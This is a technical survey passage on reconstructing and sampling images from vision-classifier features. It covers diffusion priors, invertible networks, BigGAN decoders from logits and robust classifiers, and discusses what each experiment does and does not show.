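It is better to treat the image as a hypothesis and test it without the decoder. The survey describes a case in which researchers searched for images that a captioning network would describe as a bird sitting on a branch, and got branches and trees without birds. Then, without using the decoder, they erased the bird from a real photograph, and the network's caption still included a bird. The mower could be tested the same way, by erasing the grass from a photograph and checking whether the logit falls.

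### Diffusion models as priors

Recent work replaces the decoder with a diffusion model, a generator that forms an image by removing noise in many small steps. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, aim to draw images from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x)),

where p(x) is the diffusion model's prior, s(x) is the activation of the feature under study, and β sets how much the activation counts. At each step of removing noise, they nudge the image toward a higher activation. They note that a handwritten penalty R(x) is a prior as well, proportional to exp(−λR(x)), so the critics' alternative also mixes the network's preferences with someone's assumptions.

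If a neuron responds equally to a mower on grass and a mower on concrete, the choice between them depends only on the prior, p(x), as it does when inverting features with Bayes' rule.

In one of their experiments, they added a reward for matching a fixed text prompt and strengthened it in stages. The feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18, but the content of the images changed completely. A high activation therefore doesn't show that everything in the picture contributes to it.

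Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 100 features of DINOv3, a vision network trained without labels. The features came from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. People rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept. At similar activations, the diffusion method scored 2.92 and an activation-maximization method without a generator scored 1.92. This supports the claim that strong priors make images easier to read. The raters didn't have to predict which new photographs would excite the feature, so the study doesn't show that they read the images correctly. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prior may favor natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that the network uses.

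*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words instead. It adjusts a text prompt until the images that Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, generates from it excite the chosen neurons. The paper also tests simpler prompts, which is a useful check on the prior. For 15 classes that the classifier recognizes by the object itself, the optimized prompts activated the right class 87.9% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the class name alone. Stable Diffusion can draw these objects without any help from the classifier, so the images reveal little about the classifier. For 15 classes where the classifier relies on incidental features such as the background, the optimized prompts reached 63.0% and the class name 43.1%. The scores varied widely between classes, but a gain of this kind can only come from the classifier's responses.

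In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) apply the method to an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their technique, latent visualization by optimization, shows what excites the generator's internal features. Like the 2016 method, it uses gradient ascent on a code that a fixed decoder turns into an image. But this decoder can also produce static, so its prior is too weak, and searches from random codes produced only noise for every feature they tested. They therefore start the search from an image that Stable Diffusion generates while they amplify the feature.

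The starting image then becomes a possible source of hallucinated detail. For one sparse-autoencoder feature, the search produced strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The starting images had no such diagonal, so it must have arisen in the search. Training images that excite the feature also share the diagonal, although they show unrelated objects. For another feature, the search produced human figures under two of the three conditions tested, but a plain image much like the starting one under the third.

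While choosing settings for the starting images, they also saw what looked like a house in the image for one channel. The same house appeared for unrelated channels when they used the same random seed, so it had nothing to do with the channel. This comparison takes little work and would be useful for any of these methods. It involves changing the neuron while keeping the prior and the starting point fixed, then discounting whatever stays in the picture.

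## Sampling many images for one feature vector with invertible networks

The decoders of 2015 and 2016 return a single image for each feature vector. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, argue that inversion is a one-to-many problem, so a decoder also has to model what the features leave out. Their method samples many images for the same features, and they interpret whatever varies across the samples as information the classifier has discarded and the rest as information in the features.

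### Sampling one pixel at a time

Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, had already drawn varied images from features. They used an autoregressive model, which generates an image one pixel value at a time and bases each value on the ones before it. With the features φ as an extra input, the probability of a whole image is

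p(x|φ) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, φ).

Training maximizes the probability the model assigns to the original images. A squared-error decoder is the special case in which p(x|φ) is a Gaussian with the same fixed spread for every pixel. A more flexible distribution can have separate peaks at red and green, whereas the Gaussian has a single peak at brown.

Nash and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits shifted, rotated and scaled at random. The classifier used global pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature over the whole image. Squared-error reconstructions from its features were very blurry. Images sampled for the same feature vector were sharp and showed the digit in different positions, but always with the same rotation and handwriting style. The classifier had therefore discarded position but kept rotation and style, which the blurry reconstructions could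 not show.

The model's probabilities also give a lower bound on how much information the features contain. By this estimate, global pooling discarded about 4.5 nats, enough to distinguish 90 equally likely positions. That is plausible for digits on a 40 × 40 pixel canvas, but the figure is only approximate because it is the difference between two bounds.

Nash and colleagues work with tiny images and acknowledge that estimating probabilities gets harder as images get larger. Rombach and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by sampling a short code instead of pixels.

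### A code for the whole image and a variable for what is missing

The code comes from an autoencoder. Its encoder E compresses a 128 × 128 pixel image into a code u of 128 numbers, and its decoder D turns the code back into an image. Rombach and colleagues trained it with a feature loss and a discriminator, much as in DeePSiM. They need only one autoencoder per image dataset and reuse it for every layer, so differences between layers can't come from different image generators.

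The code has only 128 numbers to represent 49,152 pixel values, so it is bound to lose some detail, even though it is meant to keep everything in the image, including what the classifier ignores. D fills in the lost detail, always in the same way for the same code. Passing a photograph through E and D without the classifier would show which details are lost.

A second network, t, takes the code and the features and computes v = t(u|φ), which also has 128 numbers. v should hold exactly the information that the features lack. In the apple example, φ records the shape, so v should record the color and nothing about the shape. If v also recorded the shape, every new v would change the shape, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores it.

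In a companion paper, *Network-to-Network Translation with Conditional Invertible Neural Networks* (2020), Rombach, Esser and Ommer show that the training loss for t is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the information that v and φ share. Lowering the loss therefore pushes the two toward independence. Because t is invertible, φ and v together still always determine u.

Once v is independent of φ and follows a standard normal distribution, drawing an image takes four steps:

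1. The classifier computes the features φ of a photograph.
2. A random number generator draws 128 values for v from the standard normal distribution.
3. The network t runs backward and gives the code u = t⁻¹(v|φ).
4. The decoder D turns u into an image.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 gives another image for the same features. In the companion paper, the three researchers also replaced t with an ordinary network that returns a single code for each φ. This worked for the early layers of a network that labels regions of a picture, but at the last layer it produced only an average image.

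### How the network runs in both directions

Ardizzone, Lüth and colleagues (2019), in *Guided Image Generation with Conditional Invertible Neural Networks*, had used such a network to add color to grayscale photographs. Its basic unit, the coupling block, splits its input into two halves, u₁ and u₂, and changes one half at a time:

w₁ = u₁ · exp(a₁(u₂, φ)) + b₁(u₂, φ)

w₂ = u₂ · exp(a₂(w₁, φ)) + b₂(w₁, φ)

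Here a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ are ordinary networks. To run the block backward, one puts the known w₁ into a₂ and b₂, subtracts the shift from w₂ and divides by the scale, which gives u₂. The same procedure with u₂ gives u₁. This doesn't require inverting the inner networks, so they can be as complicated as necessary. Rombach and colleagues stack 20 blocks and shuffle the numbers between blocks.

The change-of-variables formula turns the simple distribution of v into a distribution over codes:

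p(u|φ) = p(v) · |det ∂v/∂u|, where v = t(u|φ).

The determinant measures how much t stretches the space around u. If t stretches a small region of codes over a large region of v, random draws of v will often land in that large region, so those codes are likely. For a coupling block, the logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the outputs of a₁ and a₂.

Training maximizes the probability of the codes of real images, which means minimizing the average of

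½‖t(E(x)|Φ(x))‖² − log|det ∂v/∂u|

over the training images. The first term pulls v toward zero. The second stops t from achieving this by shrinking all codes to a point.

A case with a single number shows what t learns. Suppose u is just a hue, and among images with the features φ it has mean m and standard deviation s. If t can only shift and rescale, so that v = (u − k)/r, the average loss is

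E(u − k)² / (2r²) + ln r.

The loss is lowest at k = m and r = s, so running t backward gives the hue u = m + s·v. If the features determine the hue, s is close to zero and every v gives nearly the same hue; otherwise, s is large and the hue changes from sample to sample. If s were exactly zero, the loss could decrease without limit, so Rombach and colleagues add random noise to the codes.

### FID scores on AlexNet

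Rombach and colleagues compared their images with DeePSiM's by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. To compute it, one passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and compares the mean and covariance of its features in the two sets:

FID = ‖m − m_r‖² + Tr(C + C_r − 2(C C_r)^(1/2)).

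Here m and C are the mean and covariance for the generated images, and m_r and C_r are those for the real ones. A lower score is better, and 0 means the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

Both methods were trained on the same animal photographs. Rombach and colleagues rebuilt DeePSiM with their own, newer decoder design, so the table doesn't describe the original 2016 version. "Output" refers to the class probabilities after the softmax.

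| AlexNet layer | Invertible network | DeePSiM, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| CONV5 | 23.6 ± 0.5 | 25.2 |
| FC6 | 24.3 ± 0.7 | 24.9 |
| FC7 | 24.9 ± 0.4 | 27.2 |
| FC8 | 26.4 ± 0.4 | 36.1 |
| Output | 27.4 ± 0.3 | 352.6 |

The invertible network's lead is small up to FC7 and within the margin of error at FC6. The lead is much larger at the output, where nearly all of the 1,000 probabilities are close to zero and a decoder may struggle to use the tiny differences between them. Missing information probably explains little of this gap. The difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities, so the softmax removes only a constant shared by all the logits.

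The FID of 27.4 doesn't show that the invertible network t used the features either. Even if t ignored them completely, it could still produce typical codes, and D would turn those into convincing animals. FID pools all the images before comparing them, so it doesn't measure whether each image matches its features. If the reconstructions were shuffled so that the wolf's features came with the snow leopard's picture, the score would stay the same.

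A controlled test in *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs* (2019) confirms this. FID remained constant as the images deviated further from the scale, orientation or position that their conditions specified. For the same reason, *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs* (2022) rules out FID for judging whether a generator follows its conditions.

FID can be misleading even about realism. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) gave a diffusion model more steps to form each image, which generally raised the images' scores on a learned measure of human preference. FID improved when they compared the images with two collections of faces, but got worse with ImageNet and two other varied collections. For varied collections, FID depended more on how well the images covered the range of real photographs than on the quality of each image.

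FID therefore supports the claim that the samples look natural at every depth. Re-encoding the samples would test whether they fit the features, but Rombach and colleagues do not report doing this.

### Pose and glasses in FaceNet

FaceNet is a face recognition network that gives photographs of the same person similar features. Rombach and colleagues drew 250 samples for each of 100 photographs at several FaceNet layers. The variance among samples grew roughly exponentially with depth, and head pose varied more at deeper layers. A network that identifies people from any angle should behave this way.

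Surprisingly, if the person in the photograph wore glasses, the glasses remained visible at every layer, even in the average of the samples. FaceNet apparently encodes glasses as part of a person's identity, although people can take them off.

The prior probably doesn't explain the glasses, since most portraits show people without them and a sampler that followed only the prior would rarely draw them. If a person without glasses appeared without them in every sample, that would be much weaker evidence, because the prior alone could explain it.

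A second experiment supports the finding. Rombach and colleagues edited one property of a face at a time, such as hair color, age or glasses, and measured how far FaceNet's features moved. Gender and glasses had particularly large effects. This test doesn't involve sampling, but the edits came from the same autoencoder and sometimes changed other properties too. For example, changing the gender also changed the length of the hair.

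### Color and digit during training

Rombach and colleagues also followed a small classifier, SqueezeNet, as it learned to recognize handwritten digits in random colors on randomly colored backgrounds. Because the colors are random, the sampler can't guess them from the digit and can recover them only from the classifier's features.

They trained another invertible network to rearrange the code into separate groups of numbers for the digit, its color and the background color. It learned these groups from pairs of images that share one property. They could then calculate how much of the variation in each group the classifier's features explain:

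| Training steps | Digit | Background color |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.57% | 38.44% |
| 36,000 | 36.08% | 2.76% |

Accordingly, samples drawn early in training shared a background color but showed different digits, while later samples showed the same digit on different backgrounds.

The companion paper includes a similar comparison for a network that assigns each part of a picture to a category such as "cat" or "grass". Samples generated from only the final map of categories showed animals in many colors, while samples generated from the scores used to compute that map varied much less. The scores therefore contain information about an animal's color that the network doesn't need for its task.

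### Keeping v and changing the features

Because v is separate from the features, one can also keep v fixed and change the features. Rombach and colleagues used this to study adversarial attacks, which change an image almost invisibly so that a classifier mislabels it. They took v from a photograph of a Siamese cat and combined it with the features of an attacked copy, which ResNet-101 labeled a mountain lion. Features from early layers still produced the cat, but those from deeper layers shifted the image toward a mountain lion. At each layer, v, t and D were the same for the original and the attacked copy, so the difference must have come from the features.

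### Texture in ResNet-50

Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2018 that classifiers trained on ImageNet recognize objects mainly by texture, and that training on stylized images, which have the textures of paintings, makes them rely on shape. Rombach and colleagues tested this by sampling images for feature vectors from the second-to-last layer of two ResNet-50 classifiers, one trained on ordinary photographs and one on stylized images. For this experiment, they used BigGAN, a large image generator, both as the decoder and to produce the training data.

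Both classifiers gave suitable samples for ordinary photographs. For patches of pure texture, such as fur, the features of the standard classifier produced whole animals of the right class, but for stylized images its samples no longer showed the original object. With the classifier trained on stylized images, samples for stylized images still showed the object, while texture patches did not produce whole animals of the right class. Its features even turned sketches into realistic objects.

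The animals drawn from texture patches are mostly hallucinated, since a patch of fur has no head or legs. But which animal appears shows that texture is enough for the standard classifier to identify a class, though texture may not be its main cue in ordinary photographs.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the broader claim that these classifiers favor texture. They suppressed shape, texture or color separately, rather than making shape and texture conflict, and measured how much each change hurt recognition. They found that the classifiers depended mostly on local shape. A patch of fur or scales also contains small local shapes, so Rombach and colleagues' samples are compatible with reliance on either texture or local shape. Rombach and colleagues' comparison does show that training on stylized images changes what the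 features contain.

### When varying details are in the features after all

With a perfect sampler, half of the resampling rule is certain, because if two samples have exactly the same features but different colors, the features can't determine the color. Real samplers don't match the features exactly, so a detail may vary between samples because the sampler failed to use information in the features.

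Nash and colleagues measured this by re-encoding samples for 500 test images and using the training image with the closest features as a benchmark. For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, the samples were closer than the benchmark at both convolutional layers. At the fully connected layer they were farther away, with an average distance of 0.739 compared with 0.528. Even the best of ten samples averaged 0.579.

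At that layer, then, a different real photograph usually matches the features better than a sample does, so some of the variation among the samples must be error. Anyone applying the rule should first re-encode the samples and ignore those whose features don't closely match the target.

### When the sampler lacks variety

The other half of the rule, that a detail constant across samples must be in the features, fails if the sampler produces too little variety. GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of images. Nash and colleagues point to a GAN for inverting classifier features whose samples varied less than real images with similar features. Its training included a reward for variety to keep it from always returning the same image, but no principle determines how large that reward should be.

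Newer methods can have the same problem. According to Perera and colleagues, some flow-matching models, which gradually transform a random starting point into an image, learn to base that point on the input. The variance of the starting points then tends to collapse during training. One recent inversion method uses no noise and returns a single image.

Maximum-likelihood training helps keep a model from leaving out some kinds of image, as Ardizzone and colleagues explain, because every training image to which the model assigns a low probability adds a large loss. If 70% of the apples in the training images are red and 30% are green, a model with the correct probabilities has an average loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61. A model that gives green a probability of only 1% has a loss of 1.39, and one that gives it zero probability has an infinite loss. A GAN's discriminator penalizes such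 an omission only weakly.

Even a good sampler can seem to lack variety if one draws too few images. If green had a probability of 26%, ten samples would still all be red about 5% of the time. With 250 samples, as in the FaceNet experiment, an alternative would be missed that often only if its probability were about 1.2%.

One way to detect a lack of variety is to give the sampler features that are known to omit something. In colorization, for example, the grayscale input omits color, and Ardizzone and colleagues' network produced clearly different colors for the same image. When it isn't known what the features omit, one can find real photographs with nearly the same features, as Nash and colleagues did, and check whether the photographs differ from each other more than the samples do.

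### When the prior alone fixes a detail

The rule can also fail with a perfect sampler. Suppose the features indicate a sunny beach but contain no color information. Nearly all photographs of sunny beaches have a blue sky, so a perfect sampler of p(x|φ) draws a blue sky nearly every time. The sky's color is constant across the samples, but it comes from the prior, not the features.

In *Conditional Invertible Neural Networks for Diverse Image-to-Image Translation* (2021), which also covers coloring grayscale photographs, sky and vegetation reverted to their typical colors. Drawing more samples or training a better sampler would not change this, because skies are usually blue.

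Comparing samples across photographs can expose the problem. If the sky is blue in the samples for every beach, a constant blue sky for one beach doesn't show that its features encode the color. Rombach and colleagues' measure of how much the classifier discards includes this comparison, because it divides the variance among samples for one photograph by the variance among samples for all photographs. If the sky is always the same blue apart from small random differences, both variances are tiny and about equal, so the ratio is close to 1. This correctly indicates that the features explain none of the variation.

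A more direct control is to color the sky in the input green, much as Dosovitskiy and Brox recolored the apple. If the sky in the samples turns green too, the features contain its color. If it stays blue, the sampler may be unable to produce green skies because there were none in its training images. One can then compare the classifier's features for the blue and green versions directly. If they are identical, the features don't reflect the change.

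## Reconstructing images from logits in standard and robust classifiers

Dosovitskiy and Brox's reconstructions from AlexNet's logits had the right colors and a rough layout, but many of the objects were hard to recognize. Either the logits lacked the detail or the decoder failed to extract it. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021), Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the decoder. They trained a much stronger one on the logits of newer classifiers, and its best reconstructions could pass for the original photograph at a quick glance.

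The study covers three ImageNet classifiers: a standard ResNet-152, a robust ResNet-152 and Inception-v3. A robust classifier is trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input. All images are 64 × 64 pixels.

### A generator controlled by logits

The decoder is the generator of BigGAN, which Rombach and colleagues also used. BigGAN normally receives a class label and generates an image of that class. Teterwak and colleagues instead gave it the whole logit vector z, along with 120 random numbers, so the decoder can generate many images from one logit vector.

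The logits act on the generator through batch normalization. This step takes each channel, meaning the output of one filter, and gives it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across a batch of images. The generator then rescales and shifts the channel by amounts that depend on the logits:

y′ = γ(z) · (y − mean(y)) / std(y) + β(z).

Small two-layer networks compute γ and β for each channel. For example, the logits of a meadow scene can strengthen a channel that produces grass texture. Because γ and β apply to a whole channel, the logits can place an object on the left only by strengthening channels that are already active there. This design may therefore cause some of the position errors described below.

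The discriminator receives an image x and a logit vector z and computes

D(x, z) = (w₁ + W₂z)ᵀΨ(x) = w₁ᵀΨ(x) + (W₂z)ᵀΨ(x),

where Ψ is a deep network that turns the image into a list of features. The term with w₁ doesn't depend on the logits, so it can only reflect how realistic the image is. The term with W₂ is large when the image's features point in the same direction as W₂z, so it measures whether the image fits the logits. A perfect picture of a snow leopard would score well on realism but badly on agreement if the logits came from a wolf.

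Discriminator training pushes D above 1 for real photographs and below −1 for generated images, while generator training pushes D up for generated images. This single loss replaces the weighted sum of three losses in DeePSiM. The generated images never pass through the classifier during training, so the discriminator must learn from examples which images go with which logits. Re-encoding is therefore a more independent test here than for DeePSiM, whose training usually compared images using AlexNet itself.

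### Human judgments and LPIPS disagree

For a fair comparison, Teterwak and colleagues retrained DeePSiM on the logits of the robust ResNet. They then showed four people 64 photographs, each alongside the two decoders' reconstructions of it, and asked which reconstruction was closer to the original. The participants chose the new decoder's reconstruction 87.5% of the time.

LPIPS, a distance between deep-network features that Zhang and colleagues developed to match human judgments, slightly favored DeePSiM. Lower values are better:

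| Classifier | Decoder | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-152 | DeePSiM | 0.3092 |
| Robust ResNet-152 | BigGAN | 0.3138 |
| Standard ResNet-152 | BigGAN | 0.3755 |
| Inception-v3 | BigGAN | 0.3881 |

Teterwak and colleagues explain that DeePSiM has an advantage on LPIPS because it is trained to minimize a very similar loss. Human judges avoid that problem, but they may favor the sharper of two reconstructions when neither is accurate.

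Both decoders received the same logits, so the difference between their reconstructions can't be due to the logits. The result supports the claim that DeePSiM missed information in the robust ResNet's logits. The claim remains untested for AlexNet because Teterwak and colleagues did not apply their new decoder to it.

Viewers showed little preference between reconstructions from the two standard classifiers, choosing the ResNet's 52.7% of the time. With 256 choices, that difference could easily be due to chance. Teterwak and colleagues thought the ResNet images were truer to the originals, and the Inception images more stereotypical but often more photorealistic. In one reconstruction, a red T-shirt became purple and its design changed.

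### Mirror images and upright animals

The reconstructions usually preserved color, texture and the general background. They often lost left-right orientation, the exact positions of objects, background details and the number of objects, such as how many hockey players or dogs there were. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that orientation and position disappear because the classifiers were trained on altered copies of each photograph and so learned to ignore such differences.

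Drawing new random numbers for the same logits mostly changed the pose, size and position of objects. For example, a dog's body was sometimes to the left of its face and sometimes to the right. Dogs in photographs face both ways, so a sampler should produce both if the logits don't record the direction.

The generator often mirrored images from left to right but did not turn them upside down. Nearly all animals in ImageNet are upright, so the prior alone could keep them that way, and the resampling rule cannot establish here that the logits encode which way is up.

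Teterwak and colleagues rotated photographs by 90 degrees, reconstructed them from the robust ResNet's logits and rotated the results back. The reconstructions badly distorted the animals but preserved textures, such as brush in the background, fairly well. Textures look much the same in any orientation, so the classifier and the decoder had both been trained on similar ones.

The experiment doesn't show whether the classifier failed to encode a sideways animal or the decoder failed to reconstruct one. Either way, the well-formed animals in ordinary reconstructions depend partly on the usual orientation of animals in photographs.

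The decoder could also cause the wrong number of objects in a reconstruction. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tests what can be predicted directly from logits, without making a picture. It reports that the largest final-layer logits often predict the number or color of background objects well above chance. The top two logits contain little of this information, but a modest number is enough. These results come from other models, so they don't show that ResNet-152's logits contain a usable count.

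### Half of the reconstructions change class

Teterwak and colleagues also re-encoded reconstructions of 500 photographs from 50 classes. They checked how often the classifier predicted the same class for the reconstruction as for the original:

| Original photograph | Robust ResNet-152 | Standard ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 54% | 49.3% |
| Misclassified | 35% | 29.9% |

With 1,000 classes, a random guess would match about 0.1% of the time, so the reconstructions preserve a lot of what the classifier responds to. Yet about half of the reconstructions of correctly classified photographs change class, so their logits can't match the originals, however good the pictures look. Perhaps the decoder produced the markings of a related dog breed, or left out a small pattern that the classifier relies on.

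Mahendran and Vedaldi's optimized images usually kept their class more often, even though some looked odd. The rates aren't directly comparable because the networks differ, but making images look natural and keeping their class are clearly separate achievements.

The gap between the robust and the standard network is small enough to be chance in a sample of this size. Each network also evaluated its own reconstructions, and the choice of evaluating classifier can greatly affect the result. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, reconstructed the faces of people in a robust classifier's training data and used two other classifiers to identify them. The standard classifier identified the intended person in 43.0% of the images, and the robust one did so in 90.1% of the same images.

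A later method builds agreement with the logits into the reconstruction. Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks*, train a substitute network g to imitate the classifier. Its structure guarantees an exact right inverse, so for any logits y they can compute an image that g maps to y. They then let a diffusion model form a picture and correct it at every step. Write q(x) for everything about the image that g discards. In the ideal case, a correction of strength λ turns the image x into x′ with

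g(x′) = (1 − λ)g(x) + λy, q(x′) = q(x).

At λ = 1, the corrected image has exactly the target logits, and the prior supplies everything in q. Ehrlich and colleagues therefore describe the result as one sample from the pre-images, and its pixels need not match the original's. The logits are guaranteed to match only for the substitute classifier, so the original classifier could still assign the image to another class.

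### Reconstructions of misclassified photographs

Teterwak and colleagues found that their decoder reconstructed misclassified photographs about as faithfully as correctly classified ones. If the logits conveyed little more than the predicted class, the decoder would have turned a misclassified photograph into an object of the wrong class. It must therefore get the content from the full pattern of logits, which agrees with Dosovitskiy and Brox's finding that the five largest matter little. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that the classifier represents the misclassified images well but draws the boundaries between classes in the wrong places.

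When reconstructions of misclassified photographs were re-encoded, only 35% of those from the robust ResNet and 29.9% from the standard one reproduced the original mistake. Misclassified photographs probably lie close to a class boundary, where a slight change in the logits is enough to change the class. A reconstruction is of limited use for finding out why the classifier failed, because the classifier usually doesn't make the same mistake on it.

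Adversarial changes to the input affected reconstructions from the two ResNets differently. After an attack that changed no pixel by more than 0.1, the image reconstructed from the standard network's logits had a different color and shape and no longer looked like a fire engine. Reconstructions from the robust network stayed largely intact even when the attack changed the label. The decoder was the same before and after the attack, so the change in the fire engine image must have come from the logits.

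### Brightness and a constant that the softmax removes

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the softmax output, so the training loss does not depend on this constant. In the robust ResNet, it nevertheless reflects properties of the image. When Teterwak and colleagues added constants between −0.3 and 0.3 to the logits, the contrast and sharpness of the reconstructions changed. Multiplying the logits by constants between about 0.5 and 2 had a similar effect and left the content almost unchanged.

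They confirmed the link with brightness without using the decoder, so the effect in the reconstructions is not just an artifact of the decoder. They changed the brightness of photographs, computed the new logits and calculated the constant that best turned the new logits back into the original ones. This constant rose with brightness for the robust ResNet, but rose and then fell for the standard ResNet.

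### Inverting a robust classifier without an image prior

Robust classifiers had already attracted attention because they seemed to need no image prior at all. To train one, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, minimize

E[ max L(x + δ, y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ],

where L is the classification loss for an image x with label y. For every training image, the procedure looks for the small change δ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

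They then inverted the features R(x) from the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50. The search starts from one photograph, x₁, and changes its pixels to match the features of another, x₂:

minimize ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖ over δ.

This method optimizes each image separately, without total variation or any other regularizer. With the standard network, the result often still looked like the starting photograph even though its features nearly matched the target's. With the robust network, the result resembled the target photograph from every starting point tested, and the method also worked for objects from classes outside the training data.

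Engstrom and colleagues also limited how far the search could move from the starting image. In the standard network, small changes to the image were enough to get close to the target features. In the robust network, the search couldn't get close to them until the limit was much larger than the ε used in training.

Adversarial training suppresses the features' response to small changes, but large visible changes still affect them. This resolves an apparent conflict with Behrmann and colleagues, who point out that features are hard to invert when they barely respond to large changes.

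The standard network's features may still contain the target photograph's content despite the failed reconstruction. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search likewise missed object positions that a decoder could recover from AlexNet's logits.

Engstrom and colleagues argue that methods with an added image prior are not fully faithful to the model, a problem their own search avoids. But they describe adversarial training as a prior on features, one that makes the classifier's invariances more like those of human vision. They have moved the prior from the inversion into the classifier, so their images can't show what an ordinary classifier retains.

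Reconstruction quality also depends on the search. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, inverted a robust network much better after adding random noise to its weights once, before the search began. The search then took about 200 steps instead of 8,000 and produced clearer images. The target features were the same, so the improvement can't come from extra information in them.

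### More information or easier access

Robust features could contain more information about the image, or the same information in a form that is easier to extract. Teterwak and colleagues argue that they can distinguish these explanations with their decoder, because it doesn't use the classifier's gradients and so doesn't benefit from smoother ones. Viewers judged the reconstruction from the robust ResNet closer to the original than the one from the standard ResNet in 76.5% of comparisons. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that robust logits contain more information about the image.

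That rules out better gradients as the explanation, but some features can also be easier for a decoder to learn from than others. Suppose one classifier records an apple's hue as 0.3127 and another reverses the digits, recording 0.7213. Both numbers contain the same information, but the nearly identical hue 0.3128 becomes 0.8213 when reversed. A decoder tends to give similar outputs for similar features, so it would quickly learn the plain version and might never learn the reversed one.

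Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, treat what a decoder recovers as depending on both the features and the decoder. In simple cases where they could calculate the information in the features exactly, recovery tracked it closely for the best possible decoder, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but less closely for restricted decoders. When comparing two sets of weights for a layer, they also tried larger decoders to see whether the same set still gave better recovery. If a robust network's lead shrank as the decoders grew, it would be likelier that its features were easier to decode than that they held more information.

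Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) ran a rough version of this test in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*. They trained the same small decoder on the CONV5 features of a standard and a robust AlexNet. With a pixel loss alone, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) was 17.6 decibels for the standard features and 19.9 for the robust ones, or roughly 40% less squared error. This is their cleanest comparison, because when they added a feature loss, they computed it with the network being inverted, which gave the two decoders different training objectives.

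They also compared the small decoder (4.7 million weights) with DeePSiM (12.7 million). All three decoders in the table used pixel, feature and adversarial losses. SSIM measures structural similarity, and higher values are better for both PSNR and SSIM.

| Decoder and features | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder, standard features | 15.1 | 0.307 | 0.547 |
| Small decoder, robust features | 17.2 | 0.358 | 0.567 |
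| DeePSiM, standard features | 15.3 | 0.417 | 0.531 |

With the larger decoder, standard features did better than robust ones on SSIM and LPIPS, though not on PSNR. Teterwak and colleagues noted that DeePSiM has an unfair advantage on LPIPS, but the SSIM result suggests that a small decoder fails to recover some of the information in standard features.

More robustness did not always help either. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues trained AlexNet against attacks of increasing strength, where 0 means standard training:

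| Attack strength in training | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 53.7% | 49.9% | 43.8% | 39.8% | 36.3% |
| PSNR | 13.1 | 14.4 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.6 |
| SSIM | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| LPIPS | 0.657 | 0.625 | 0.614 | 0.629 | 0.644 |

SSIM and LPIPS were best at a strength of 2 and then got worse, while PSNR hardly changed after that point.

An experiment with CLIP gives better evidence for easier access. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, made CLIP robust by training it to keep the original network's features even when an attack altered the image:

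minimize max ‖Φ_orig(x) − Φ(x + δ)‖² over all small δ.

Researchers started from a gray image and searched for pixels whose features matched a photograph's. This produced pictures with the right content with the robust classifier, but only adversarial noise with the standard one.

The robust CLIP is trained to reproduce the original's features on ordinary photographs, so its features probably don't contain much more information about those photographs. The two networks differ mainly in how they respond to altered images, which determines whether a search starting from a gray image succeeds. Their features match only approximately, so the robust version could contain some added information. Still, the result fits the earlier suspicion that Onoo and colleagues failed to invert CLIP because their search was poor.

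### Digits and dog breeds

Testing on images unlike the training photographs helps separate what the features contribute to a reconstruction from what the decoder's prior contributes. Teterwak and colleagues applied their networks, trained only on ImageNet, to the small photographs of CIFAR-100, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. The reconstructions from the robust ResNet were substantially better than those from the standard one. A prior learned from ImageNet photographs contains little information about the shape of a particular handwritten digit, so the shape of a recognizable reconstruction must come from the logits.

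The standard ResNet's poor results are harder to interpret, because its logits may not encode the digit's shape or may differ too much from those the decoder was trained on. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues found a similar contrast when they enlarged photographs tenfold. PSNR rose from 17.2 to 24.0 with robust features but fell from 15.1 to 13.1 with standard ones, although enlarged pictures have less fine detail to reconstruct.

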